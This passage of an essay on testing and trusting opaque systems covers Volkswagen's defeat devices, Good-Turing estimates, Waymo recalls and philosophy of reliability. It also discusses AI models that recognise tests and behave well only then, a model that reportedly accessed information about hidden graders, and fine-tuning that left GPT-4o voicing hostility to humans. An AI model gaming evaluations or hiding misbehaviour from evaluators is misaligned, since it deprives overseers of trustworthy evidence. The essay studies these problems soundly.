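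If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a good score can be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 tests (an invented number). By the rule of three, the rate of harmful answers is roughly below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the model recognises 80% of the tests as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 600 are informative, and the bound rises to 1 in 200. If it recognises 99% of them, only 30 are informative, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

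Even this assumes that the tests a model doesn't recognise are as revealing as the ones it does. But a test that gives the model an obvious chance to do something terrible may be the easiest to recognise, and the tests it mistakes for real use may be too harmless to reveal anything.

### Fresh tests, hidden tests and observation in use

The simplest remedy for leaked answers is to write new tests. When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later that year, withdrew the recommendation. In eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

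These two figures are hard to reconcile if the models earned their scores legitimately. If none of the broken tasks could be passed, no model could have scored more than about 70%, so the best model must have passed some of them. Some of their tests were lax enough to accept incomplete fixes, and in other cases a model may have guessed or remembered details that the task description left out. New tests help with leakage, but they can have the same flaws as the old ones, and they can leak too once they are public.

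Hidden tests stay useful for longer. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, as they did for GDPval, where trained reviewers also grade the answers. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of work. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Regulators published the car test so that anyone could repeat it fairly, but this also let Volkswagen learn exactly what to recognise. Even when a test's contents are hidden, a system may still detect that it is being tested. A secret schedule of speeds would have defeated Volkswagen's stored profiles, but the car would still have been able to recognise the test from the steering wheel. METR hid its graders from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still got information about some of them.

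Observing a system in use avoids this problem if the system really is in use at the time. American regulators already had a programme for checking cars after they were sold. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that manufacturers did most of the testing, while the US Environmental Protection Agency tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither kind of check revealed the problem, and the cars had been on sale for about five years by the time the university's road tests did. Ofria's final remedy was also to watch the organisms in their normal environment. He tracked copying speeds along each family line and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. He could do this because he could measure every organism all the time and a fast one did no harm before he removed it.

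Results from use can also be hard to interpret, because conditions vary and there may be no agreed standard. When the university later tested other diesel vehicles, one of its researchers said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by emissions three or four times higher on the road than in the laboratory. In the original study, the third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly country roads. That figure is within the range for the second Volkswagen, yet nobody accused BMW of cheating. Investigators needed the whole pattern of results to see that something was wrong, and even then they didn't know why. Volkswagen gave them false explanations and supposed repairs for more than a year.

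With AI models, a lack of bad results can be just as hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, and it means that a fall in incidents could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment. METR says that an ordinary pre-release test can't determine which, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

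## How much surprise should we expect after testing?

An engineer can check whether her tests were a good guide by writing down what she expects before the system goes into use and comparing that with what happens. This also makes somewhat more concrete what Ronald and Sipper call "unsurprising surprise", which stays within well-defined bounds. They modelled their degrees of surprise on the distinction between the known, the known unknown and the unknown unknown in Henry Bauer's book about scientific literacy, but they didn't say how to find the bounds.

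For a known unknown, the engineer can state a range. The garbage robot's engineer might predict that in 90% of weeks, the robot will clear between 66% and 78% of the items it finds. (These numbers, and all others for the robot below, are invented.) After a year, she counts the weeks outside the range, and should expect about five. If the forecast was right and the weeks are independent, she would count ten or more only about 3% of the time, so a count that high means her range was probably too narrow.

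Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, since an engineer who always predicts "between 0% and 100%" will never be wrong. If two forecasters are right equally often, the one who gives narrower ranges knows more.

A range for the cleaning rate doesn't account for the possibility that the robot might block a fire exit one night. The engineer also needs to forecast how often the robot will do something it has never done before.

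### The chance of something new

Suppose she has tested the robot for 400 nights and logged every kind of misbehaviour. Some kinds turned up on dozens of nights. Nine turned up exactly once, each on a different night, such as the time it dragged a scarf down the corridor. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next night brings a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of nights:

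9/400 = 2.25%

She can use the misbehaviour she has seen to estimate how often she will meet a kind she hasn't. Exactly nine of the 400 nights showed a kind of misbehaviour that no other night showed. Any of those nine would have surprised her if it had come last, and no other night would have. The next night is one more night of the same sort, so the chance that it surprises her should be about nine in 400.

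The algebra gives the same answer. If a kind of misbehaviour has a chance p of occurring on any night, the chance that it does not occur for n nights and then occurs on the next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it occurs exactly once in n nights is n × p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives almost the first expression, because 1 − p is close to 1 when the misbehaviour is rare. The same holds when we add up the chances for all the kinds, so the engineer doesn't need to know how many there are or how likely each one is.

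At 2.25% a night, she should expect to wait about 44 nights for the next new kind, and to see about two in the next 100 nights. If the estimate were exact, the chance of seeing six or more in that time would be only about 3%. But nine is a small count, so the true nightly chance could easily be half or double the estimate. The formula also fails if she has seen nothing unusual. After 400 perfect nights it gives a chance of zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.75%.

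The estimate assumes that future nights resemble the test nights and that the robot stays the same. It also depends on how she sorts her log. If she counts bumping into each chair as a separate kind of misbehaviour, she might have 30 kinds seen once instead of nine, and the estimate rises to 7.5%. Both figures are valid because "new" means something different in each, but she has to settle the categories before she looks at the result. The log also omits any kind of misbehaviour that her oracle can't detect.

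### Counting paths like beetles

According to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), Alan Turing developed the method with I. J. Good while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists have since used it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife they have yet to find. Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. He treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program as its species.

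A previously unseen crash also counts as a new species. So if no input has crashed the program yet, the chance that the next one does is at most the chance that it belongs to a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses this upper bound as a measure of residual risk, the risk that remains after testing.

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs and found no crashes. Only 95 paths had occurred exactly once by then, so the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

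The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how rare new paths have become, though a tester without the formula would probably use it. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone about 18 minutes without finding a new path. At 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, although new paths had become roughly ten times rarer.

Böhme offers this as a partial answer to Dijkstra's remark that tests never show the absence of bugs. He argues that tests can show this with a certain likelihood that can be estimated. The claim is fair, but it covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the monitoring software can detect. If the fuzzer makes only small files, for example, the estimate doesn't apply to large ones.

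Predicting further ahead was harder. Böhme made eleven forecasts of how much of the code the fuzzer would have reached at some later time, and eight came within one percentage point. In one large miss, the forecast made ten minutes into the run was 71.7% for the fifteenth minute, and the true figure was 83.3%. The forecasts rely on later inputs resembling earlier ones, but the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches something new and makes variations on it, so one discovery can lead it into a whole new region of the program.

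Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found that their errors were fairly small and shrank as the number of inputs grew. But in 2021 Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz reported that estimates systematically understate the remaining risk if they ignore how fuzzers follow up discoveries. A robot tester who spends extra nights in the room where the robot last failed would also underestimate the risk by ignoring that choice.

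### When most of the danger is rare

Fixing each new kind of failure as it appears may not work. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, has a simple numerical argument for why. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles and drive a billion miles in testing.

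| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise that exist | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once per 100 million miles | once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during testing | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Surprises after fixing every kind seen | almost none | one per 1.01 million miles |

The developers of the second car have fixed about a thousand problems and made it 1% better. Its surprises have a heavy tail, which means that each rare event is too unlikely to expect, but there are so many of them that together they account for much of the risk.

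Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two cars apart. After a billion miles, the first car will have had practically no kinds of surprise that occurred exactly once, while the second will have had about 990. The estimate for the second car is therefore one new kind per 1.01 million miles, the same as the rate in the table. Developers of a car like the second could find out that their repairs are achieving very little if they keep a careful log and count the kinds of surprise that have occurred only once.

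Nobody has shown that real roads resemble the second case, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. His later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, supports the idea that they do by pointing out that a rare situation may contain nothing unusual. Cars encounter stop signs and pedestrians all the time. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the signpost, the car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The number of such combinations is practically unlimited.

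However, one repair may deal with thousands of rare situations. A car that stops for any large object in its lane doesn't need separate fixes for sofas and mattresses. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that engineers can make some progress by generalising from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations. How heavy the tail is therefore depends on the car as well as the road. An engineer who can't explain her system will find it hard to predict how many situations a repair will cover.

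### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, the regulator thought there had very likely been other incidents.

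In November Tanya Topka, who runs the agency's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school.

Waymo explained the problem in the recall it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. It had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no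 collisions. At two million miles a week, that is very roughly one citation per million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because Austin's buses carry cameras but many other districts' buses don't.

If Waymo's account is right, the earlier 100 million miles could not have revealed the problem. Koopman made this point in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* before the cause was settled. If the failures were new, the safe miles were driven with different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. Otherwise, Waymo had missed the failures or left them unfixed.

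Waymo had updated all the cars by 17 November, but on 12 January 2026 one of them passed another school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a different sequence of events. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, who answered no. The car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

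An engineer logging these two failures has to decide whether they are of the same kind. A parent would probably count by outcome and call the January incident a repeat, since the car passed a school bus both times. The incident is new if the engineer counts by cause, because the causes were different and a repair for one would not have prevented the other. Counting by cause is more useful for forecasting which failures remain after a repair, but it is only possible when someone can find the cause.

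The regulator now doubts that the repair worked. In November 2026 it opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

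Waymo has also recalled its software over two other uncommon situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Another recall covers cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and, in NHTSA's words, "continue driving at speed". In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when the cars could drive while it worked on a repair.

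Three recalls for three unusual situations are what we would expect from a heavy tail, but they don't prove there is one. A company that drives more miles each month will meet rare situations more often, whether or not the tail is heavy. The school-bus failures are also weaker evidence, because the first cause was an update and school buses are common. To settle the question, we would need to know how many kinds of failure Waymo has seen exactly once and how many it has seen repeatedly.

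### Scoring a reliability forecast

Since the 1980s, software engineers have had a good way to score reliability forecasts. Reliability growth models extend the trend in the gaps between failures to predict how long a program will run before it fails again. When it does fail, engineers can compare the prediction with the actual time.

For each possible waiting time, the model gives the probability that the next failure will come within that time. After the failure, the tester looks up the probability for the actual wait. If the model is calibrated, these values will spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many failures. Suppose a model keeps predicting that the garbage robot will run for ten nights on average before its next breakdown, with the same risk at every moment. It gives a probability of 1 − e^(−t/10) that the breakdown comes within t nights. If the next five breakdowns come after 2,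 1, 4, 3 and 2 nights, the values are 0.18, 0.10, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.18. All five are below 0.5. A calibrated model would produce that only once in 32 times, so this one is probably too optimistic.

Littlewood and Strigini report that no growth model is accurate for every program, and that nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a new program. They recommend running several models on the product's own failures and gradually learning which, if any, to trust. They say this often gives accurate predictions for modest levels of reliability.

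A model's track record comes from one program with one mix of common and rare faults, used in one way. If another program has a different mix, the model's assumptions fit it less well. Even the same program can pose a different forecasting problem at another site. Littlewood and Strigini mention that an operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how to measure an environment's stress in a way that would let results from one site be converted to another.

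### How well do experts predict AI?

People's forecasting records have the same weakness. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI test scores a year ahead. Their central forecast for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7%, but the best model reached 50.3%. But they overestimated how quickly image-recognition networks would become resistant to deliberately altered pictures.

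In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, began a larger comparison. It asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting short-term political and economic events, to forecast a range of developments. The first results, published in 2025, covered four questions about AI, three on test scores and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad question, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

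The four questions are not independent tests, because a person who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would get all four wrong. But the superforecasters had better records than almost anyone alive, and they earned those records on subjects that change more slowly than AI.

The institute found a similar gap in a 2025 study of biological risks. The typical expert did not expect an AI model to match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting before 2030. When researchers ran the comparison, OpenAI's o3, released that April, already matched the team.

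All of these were questions that somebody had thought to ask. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues published a result that hardly anyone had looked for, and that they had found by accident while studying something else. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. The trained model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

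Before releasing the paper, the team tested how surprising the finding was. They gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how expected each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, particularly the model's hostility to humans and its admiration for Hitler. This is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many will feel they knew it all along. It still somewhat overstates the researchers' foresight, because they only had to judge possibilities that the list supplied. Someone testing the trained model for a customer would have had to come up with the idea of asking a coding assistant about Hitler.

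Other teams have since reproduced the effect in many models, so a similar result today would surprise specialists much less.

### Predicting success on a single task

Researchers can also try to predict whether a model will succeed on one particular task it hasn't attempted, which is much more specific than a forecast of its average score.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate, before answering, whether they would know the answer to a question. The estimates were good for questions like those in training and carried over partly to other kinds of question, where they were poorly calibrated. In 2024, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo tried a method that needs fewer results from the new model. They ran the model on 100 reference questions and combined its results with the records of older models to predict its success on further questions. This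 worked about as well as a predictor trained on far more of the new model's results, provided the further questions came from the same source as the training data. On questions from elsewhere, all the methods did worse and none was clearly the best.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) is a step towards a theory. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated each task from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, and worked out how each model's success depends on those demands. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reports that the resulting predictions of success were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They outperformed predictors that work directly from the text of the task, by the widest margin on new tasks and new benchmarks.

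An accuracy of 88% has to be judged against a baseline, though. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, always predicting success is 80% accurate. The better performance on unfamiliar tasks is more interesting because it suggests that the scales capture something about why tasks are hard. Durand's ratio V/ND did roughly the same for propellers, but far more precisely.

A predictor of this kind might predict that the garbage robot will probably miss a can behind a damp curtain. But it covers only success or failure at a stated task, so it would not predict that the robot might pull the curtain down.

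### Can a good record put bounds on the unknown?

An optimist can point out that Good-Turing estimation lets the engineer estimate how often unseen kinds of misbehaviour will appear without having to imagine any of them. She can also check her predictions over time. If she predicts the number of new kinds every three months and her predictions hold up for three years, she has good evidence that her bounds on the number of surprises are reliable, even though she still can't explain the robot.

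A pessimist would reply that such a record lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. A software release can end the record overnight, as Waymo's August 2025 release apparently did. The superforecasters also earned their records through real successes, but those successes did not prepare them to forecast AI.

I think the optimist is right about how often surprises will occur, as long as the robot and the offices stay much as they were. The record is much weaker evidence about how much harm a surprise can do. Suppose the nine kinds of misbehaviour that the engineer saw only once were all harmless. At 95% confidence, up to about 28% of new kinds could still be serious. With a new kind on 2.25% of nights, a serious one could turn up as often as about every 157 nights. This estimate assumes that the nine are a fair sample of the kinds still to come, which they may not be, since the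 unseen kinds will mostly be rarer.

The engineer would need to see over a hundred new kinds of surprise, all harmless, to get the figure down to one serious surprise in ten years by counting alone. She could get there much faster by restricting what the robot can do, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off certain roads. If the robot can't get into the room with the electric heater, she doesn't have to forecast what it would do there.

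## Does trust require knowing why the system works?

Suppose the garbage robot has cleaned the same offices for three years and its engineer's forecasts have held up throughout, but she still can't say how it finds a can. Some philosophers would tell her client that the robot's record is reason enough to trust it. Others would say that nobody can project a record into the future without knowing something about why it was good.

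### The case for a good record

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend the use of opaque computer simulations. A simulation may involve more calculation steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. If scientists had to check every step before trusting the result, they could hardly ever trust a simulation.

Durán and Formanek base their answer on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, and the customer can expect this without knowing how the machine works. A lucky cup from an unreliable machine is no reason to expect another.

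Their own version, computational reliabilism, asks for more than Goldman's. Goldman doesn't require the believer to have reasons for thinking the process reliable, but Durán and Formanek do. They name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether differently built models give the same result
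- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger. Each source also needs support. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is no more reliable than the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of support ends. Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms.

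So even these defenders of opaque systems want more than a track record. The garbage robot's engineer has three years of results, but she can't verify the controller against equations because nobody wrote any.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, would similarly rather demand careful evidence that an opaque diagnostic tool is accurate at a well-defined task than an explanation of its advice. Designers of early medical expert systems wanted a program to justify its advice by citing the causes of a disease and the principles of treating it. London argues that doctors often can't do this either, because medical knowledge of causes is incomplete and sometimes wrong, and that they already prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, agree that reliability gives doctors a reason to trust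 medical AI, even without transparency.

Critics point out that a more accurate tool doesn't necessarily help patients more. A doctor has to interpret the output and decide what to do with it, so a slightly less accurate tool that she understands could lead to better treatment. This is plausible, but a reliabilist can accept it, because researchers could test it without explaining how either tool works. They could give each tool to a different group of doctors and compare how their patients fare.

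### A safer car that nobody can explain

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argues more bluntly for relying on track records in Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017). He imagines two driving systems that have been through the best available testing. The explainable one has a safety incident every 100,000 miles, and the unexplainable one has an incident every 150,000. Templeton thinks it would be "insane" for a law to require the explainable system, because that system would hurt more people.

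It is hard to disagree given these numbers, but a regulator would first have to measure them. If each system drove 6 million miles, we would expect 60 incidents from one and 40 from the other. The standard error of the difference is √(60 + 40), or 10, so a gap of 20 barely meets the usual 95% standard for ruling out chance. The result would also apply only to the software and roads tested.

Templeton also acknowledges that when the explainable car hurts someone, its developers will know why and may be better at fixing the problem. The other car's developers can make sure the same error doesn't happen again, but they can't be sure they have removed very similar ones. The explainable car needs a third fewer incidents to be as safe as the other car. If its developers can achieve that within a year, a law that looks foolish today may look sensible later, since the law will remain in force after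 the current safety comparison is out of date.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh thinks reliability isn't enough, and gives the example of a model that detects Covid from chest X-rays. A hospital trains it on two public collections, one with Covid patients and one without. The X-rays in the two collections also differ in other ways, such as how much space they leave above the patient's shoulders. The model partly relies on that space and scores very well on test X-rays from the same collections.

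In a standard philosophical example, someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and clocks are usually reliable, but she doesn't know the time because she is right only by luck. Vandenburgh argues that people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, which requires that the outputs could not easily have been wrong. The Covid model doesn't meet this requirement because a slightly different photograph of the same lungs could change its answer.

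A reliabilist can reasonably reply that if the model depends on the wrong feature, it will do badly in hospitals that take their pictures differently, and tests there will reveal the problem. On this view, the space above the shoulders matters only as a warning about future errors.

The two sides disagree about a model that uses the wrong feature but keeps getting the right answer. Suppose every hospital's X-rays happen to show more space above the shoulders of Covid patients, and the model uses that space to identify them. The reliabilist can trust the model as long as this continues, but Vandenburgh can't. The difference matters in practice when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, because someone who knows what the model relies on can predict trouble before the first patient arrives, while someone with only the model's track record has to wait for mistakes.

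### Two melting points

John Norton, a philosopher of science, has a more general objection to relying on records alone. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two arguments with the same form. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all of them do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all of them do. Only the first is a good argument, because bismuth is an element and pure samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures. Norton concludes that whether an inference from samples is good depends on facts about its subject, not on a general rule.

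The rule of three also requires knowledge beyond the test results, which can't establish on their own that the trials are independent or that the future will resemble them. The garbage robot's engineer has to know something about offices, such as whether two rooms on the same corridor have the same carpet.

But she may not need to know anything about the inside of the robot. If she draws test rooms at random from a list of all the client's rooms, that fact justifies her inference to the rest of the list. Norton's argument therefore shows that drawing an inference from a test record requires some background knowledge, as computational reliabilists accept, but not that it requires an explanation of the machine.

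The random draw helps only with the rooms on the list, as they were when she tested. She can't sample next year's rooms, so she needs some other reason to think they will be similar enough.

### Missiles over the Pacific

Two sociologists of technology, Donald MacKenzie and Trevor Pinch, have studied how engineers decide whether a test is similar enough to real use. MacKenzie's book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) describes a dispute over the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The air force tested the missiles by firing them from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that gravity varies along the route, and that crews had specially prepared the missiles for the tests. Defenders answered that they understood gravity and the guidance system well enough to allow for the differences.

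Both sides could accept every test result and still disagree about how accurate the missiles would be in a war. In a 1993 article on the sociology of testing, Pinch called the step from test to use a projection, which depends on judging that the two are similar. Any two situations differ in countless ways, so the tester has to decide which differences matter, which takes some knowledge. Durand's similarity law for propellers was a judgement of this kind in mathematical form, with the great advantage that Lesley could check it by flying.

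Military testers now have this problem with machines that make their own decisions. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from an American defence research institute, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) write that testers cannot infer how a black-box system will behave in scenarios they have not tested. They want testers to obtain a model of what drives a system's decisions, and to check that model before relying on it. Ideally, developers design the system so that testers can see how it decides; otherwise, testers have to work it out from early test data. They add that in several cases a system was a black box to testers only because its manufacturer kept the details secret.

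Their claim is too strong in general, as the random draw of office rooms shows. But nobody can draw a random sample of future wars, so they are probably right about the cases they care about most.

### Why we can trust a new airliner

John Downer, who studies how societies manage dangerous technology, thinks airliners show how engineers can know that something is extremely reliable without enough testing to prove it. Before a new model carries passengers, its manufacturer runs many tests, such as firing dead birds into a running engine. Experts disagree about how well these tests represent real flights, for example about the number and size of the birds. In any case, no feasible amount of testing could show that a system fails less often than once in a billion hours.

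In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that engineers know how reliable airliners are mainly from their record in service. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for decades, and investigators study the accidents so that engineers can remove the causes. Because manufacturers change their designs slowly, much of this record also applies to new models.

If he is right, a manufacturer that departs from established designs should get more surprises. The Boeing 787, for example, used large lithium-ion batteries where earlier airliners had used other types. Boeing had estimated, partly from tests, that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 this happened twice within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. That is at least 200 times the estimated rate. Regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had redesigned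 the battery installation.

Reliabilists can cite Downer's account as support, since it bases trust in airliners on a record of service, and can add that a passenger needs no theory of wings to benefit from it. But the record only carries over to a new model if the changes are small in the ways that matter, and somebody has to judge whether they are. A change to a tiny part can still matter, as the 787's battery did. Much of the airliners' record also exists because accident investigators found out why things failed.

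The garbage robot has no such ancestry, because a newly evolved controller may share almost nothing with the old one except its task. Developers who retrain an AI model every few months have a similar problem.

### A circuit that used unconnected parts

Engineers can usually explain a system at least in part, and Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit shows how useful a partial explanation can be. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes his attempt in the 1990s to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit was supposed to put out a steady 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other.

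He used a chip made of small units, called cells, whose functions and connections depend on bits stored in the chip's memory. He let evolution use a corner of 100 cells, which could be fully described by 1,800 bits. He started with 50 random strings of bits. He loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between them. The better strings produced the next generation, with some mixing and mutation.

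A designer would normally measure the length of a sound wave against a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible. The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect. The experiment took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests.

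Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. He fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and undid the change whenever performance suffered. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked much worse when he fixed one of them. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

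The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had been at about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly within that range. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. In both cases, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

When he moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same type.

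As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would survive. A reliabilist would like this approach. It requires no explanation of the circuit, although somebody still has to think of varying the temperature.

### What the analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later investigated how the circuit worked and found that it distinguishes the two tones when the input wave drops from high to low. Within 200 nanoseconds, the output reflects how long the input had been high, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one.

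This astonished them, because the circuit seemed to do nothing while the input was high. All its feedback loops became inactive within a few tens of nanoseconds. The researchers measured the chip's power consumption, routed internal signals out to observe them, and built a detector for very short pulses, but they found no activity that could be keeping time.

The researchers worked out most of the rest. After the input drops, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. Two other parts turn that difference into a steady output, and the researchers could reproduce this step in simulation. They also explained the cells that seemed unconnected. These lie along or right beside the paths of signals whose delays must be exactly right, so interfering with the cells changes the timing.

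They never found out how the chip remembers the length of the pulse. The full circuit didn't work in simulation or when they rebuilt it from separate chips, so the memory must depend on some physical detail of the original type of chip. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere while the input is high.

Even so, Thompson and Layzell knew enough to judge whether the circuit might work normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, as some circuits do because of their own dynamics. Half-second tests would miss such a change, and an engineer with only test results would have to run the circuit for years to rule it out over that period. But Thompson and Layzell knew that the circuit's logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, which happens 1,000 times a second with the slower tone. They concluded that such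 a change was highly unlikely.

This is the sort of local fact that Norton says an inference needs, and they could only find it by looking inside. It isn't a complete guarantee, because the reset doesn't cover the unexplained memory, where something could in principle build up from one cycle to the next. They also couldn't predict from the analysis which other chips would run the circuit well, because that depends on the one thing they didn't understand.

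### A simple part that may be perfect

Engineers can also aim to understand only a small, separate part of a system and leave the rest opaque. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows with three hypothetical cases that testing alone is least adequate for equipment that people use very often.

| Equipment | Uses over its whole life | Assumed failure chance per use | Chance of never failing |
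|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown system of one reactor | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| System on a fleet of 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 70% |
| System in a million cars | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5% |

An engineer can estimate the chance that the equipment has no dangerous fault, instead of estimating a failure rate. If she is 90% sure of this for the car system, the chance that it never fails is at least 90%, however many trips people make. Bertolino and Strigini think such a claim is plausible only for certain programs, such as a very simple, thoroughly checked program that compares a sensor reading with a limit. They would still test that program. Ariane 5's guidance software was certain to fail on the rocket's first flight, and a single realistic test would have revealed that.

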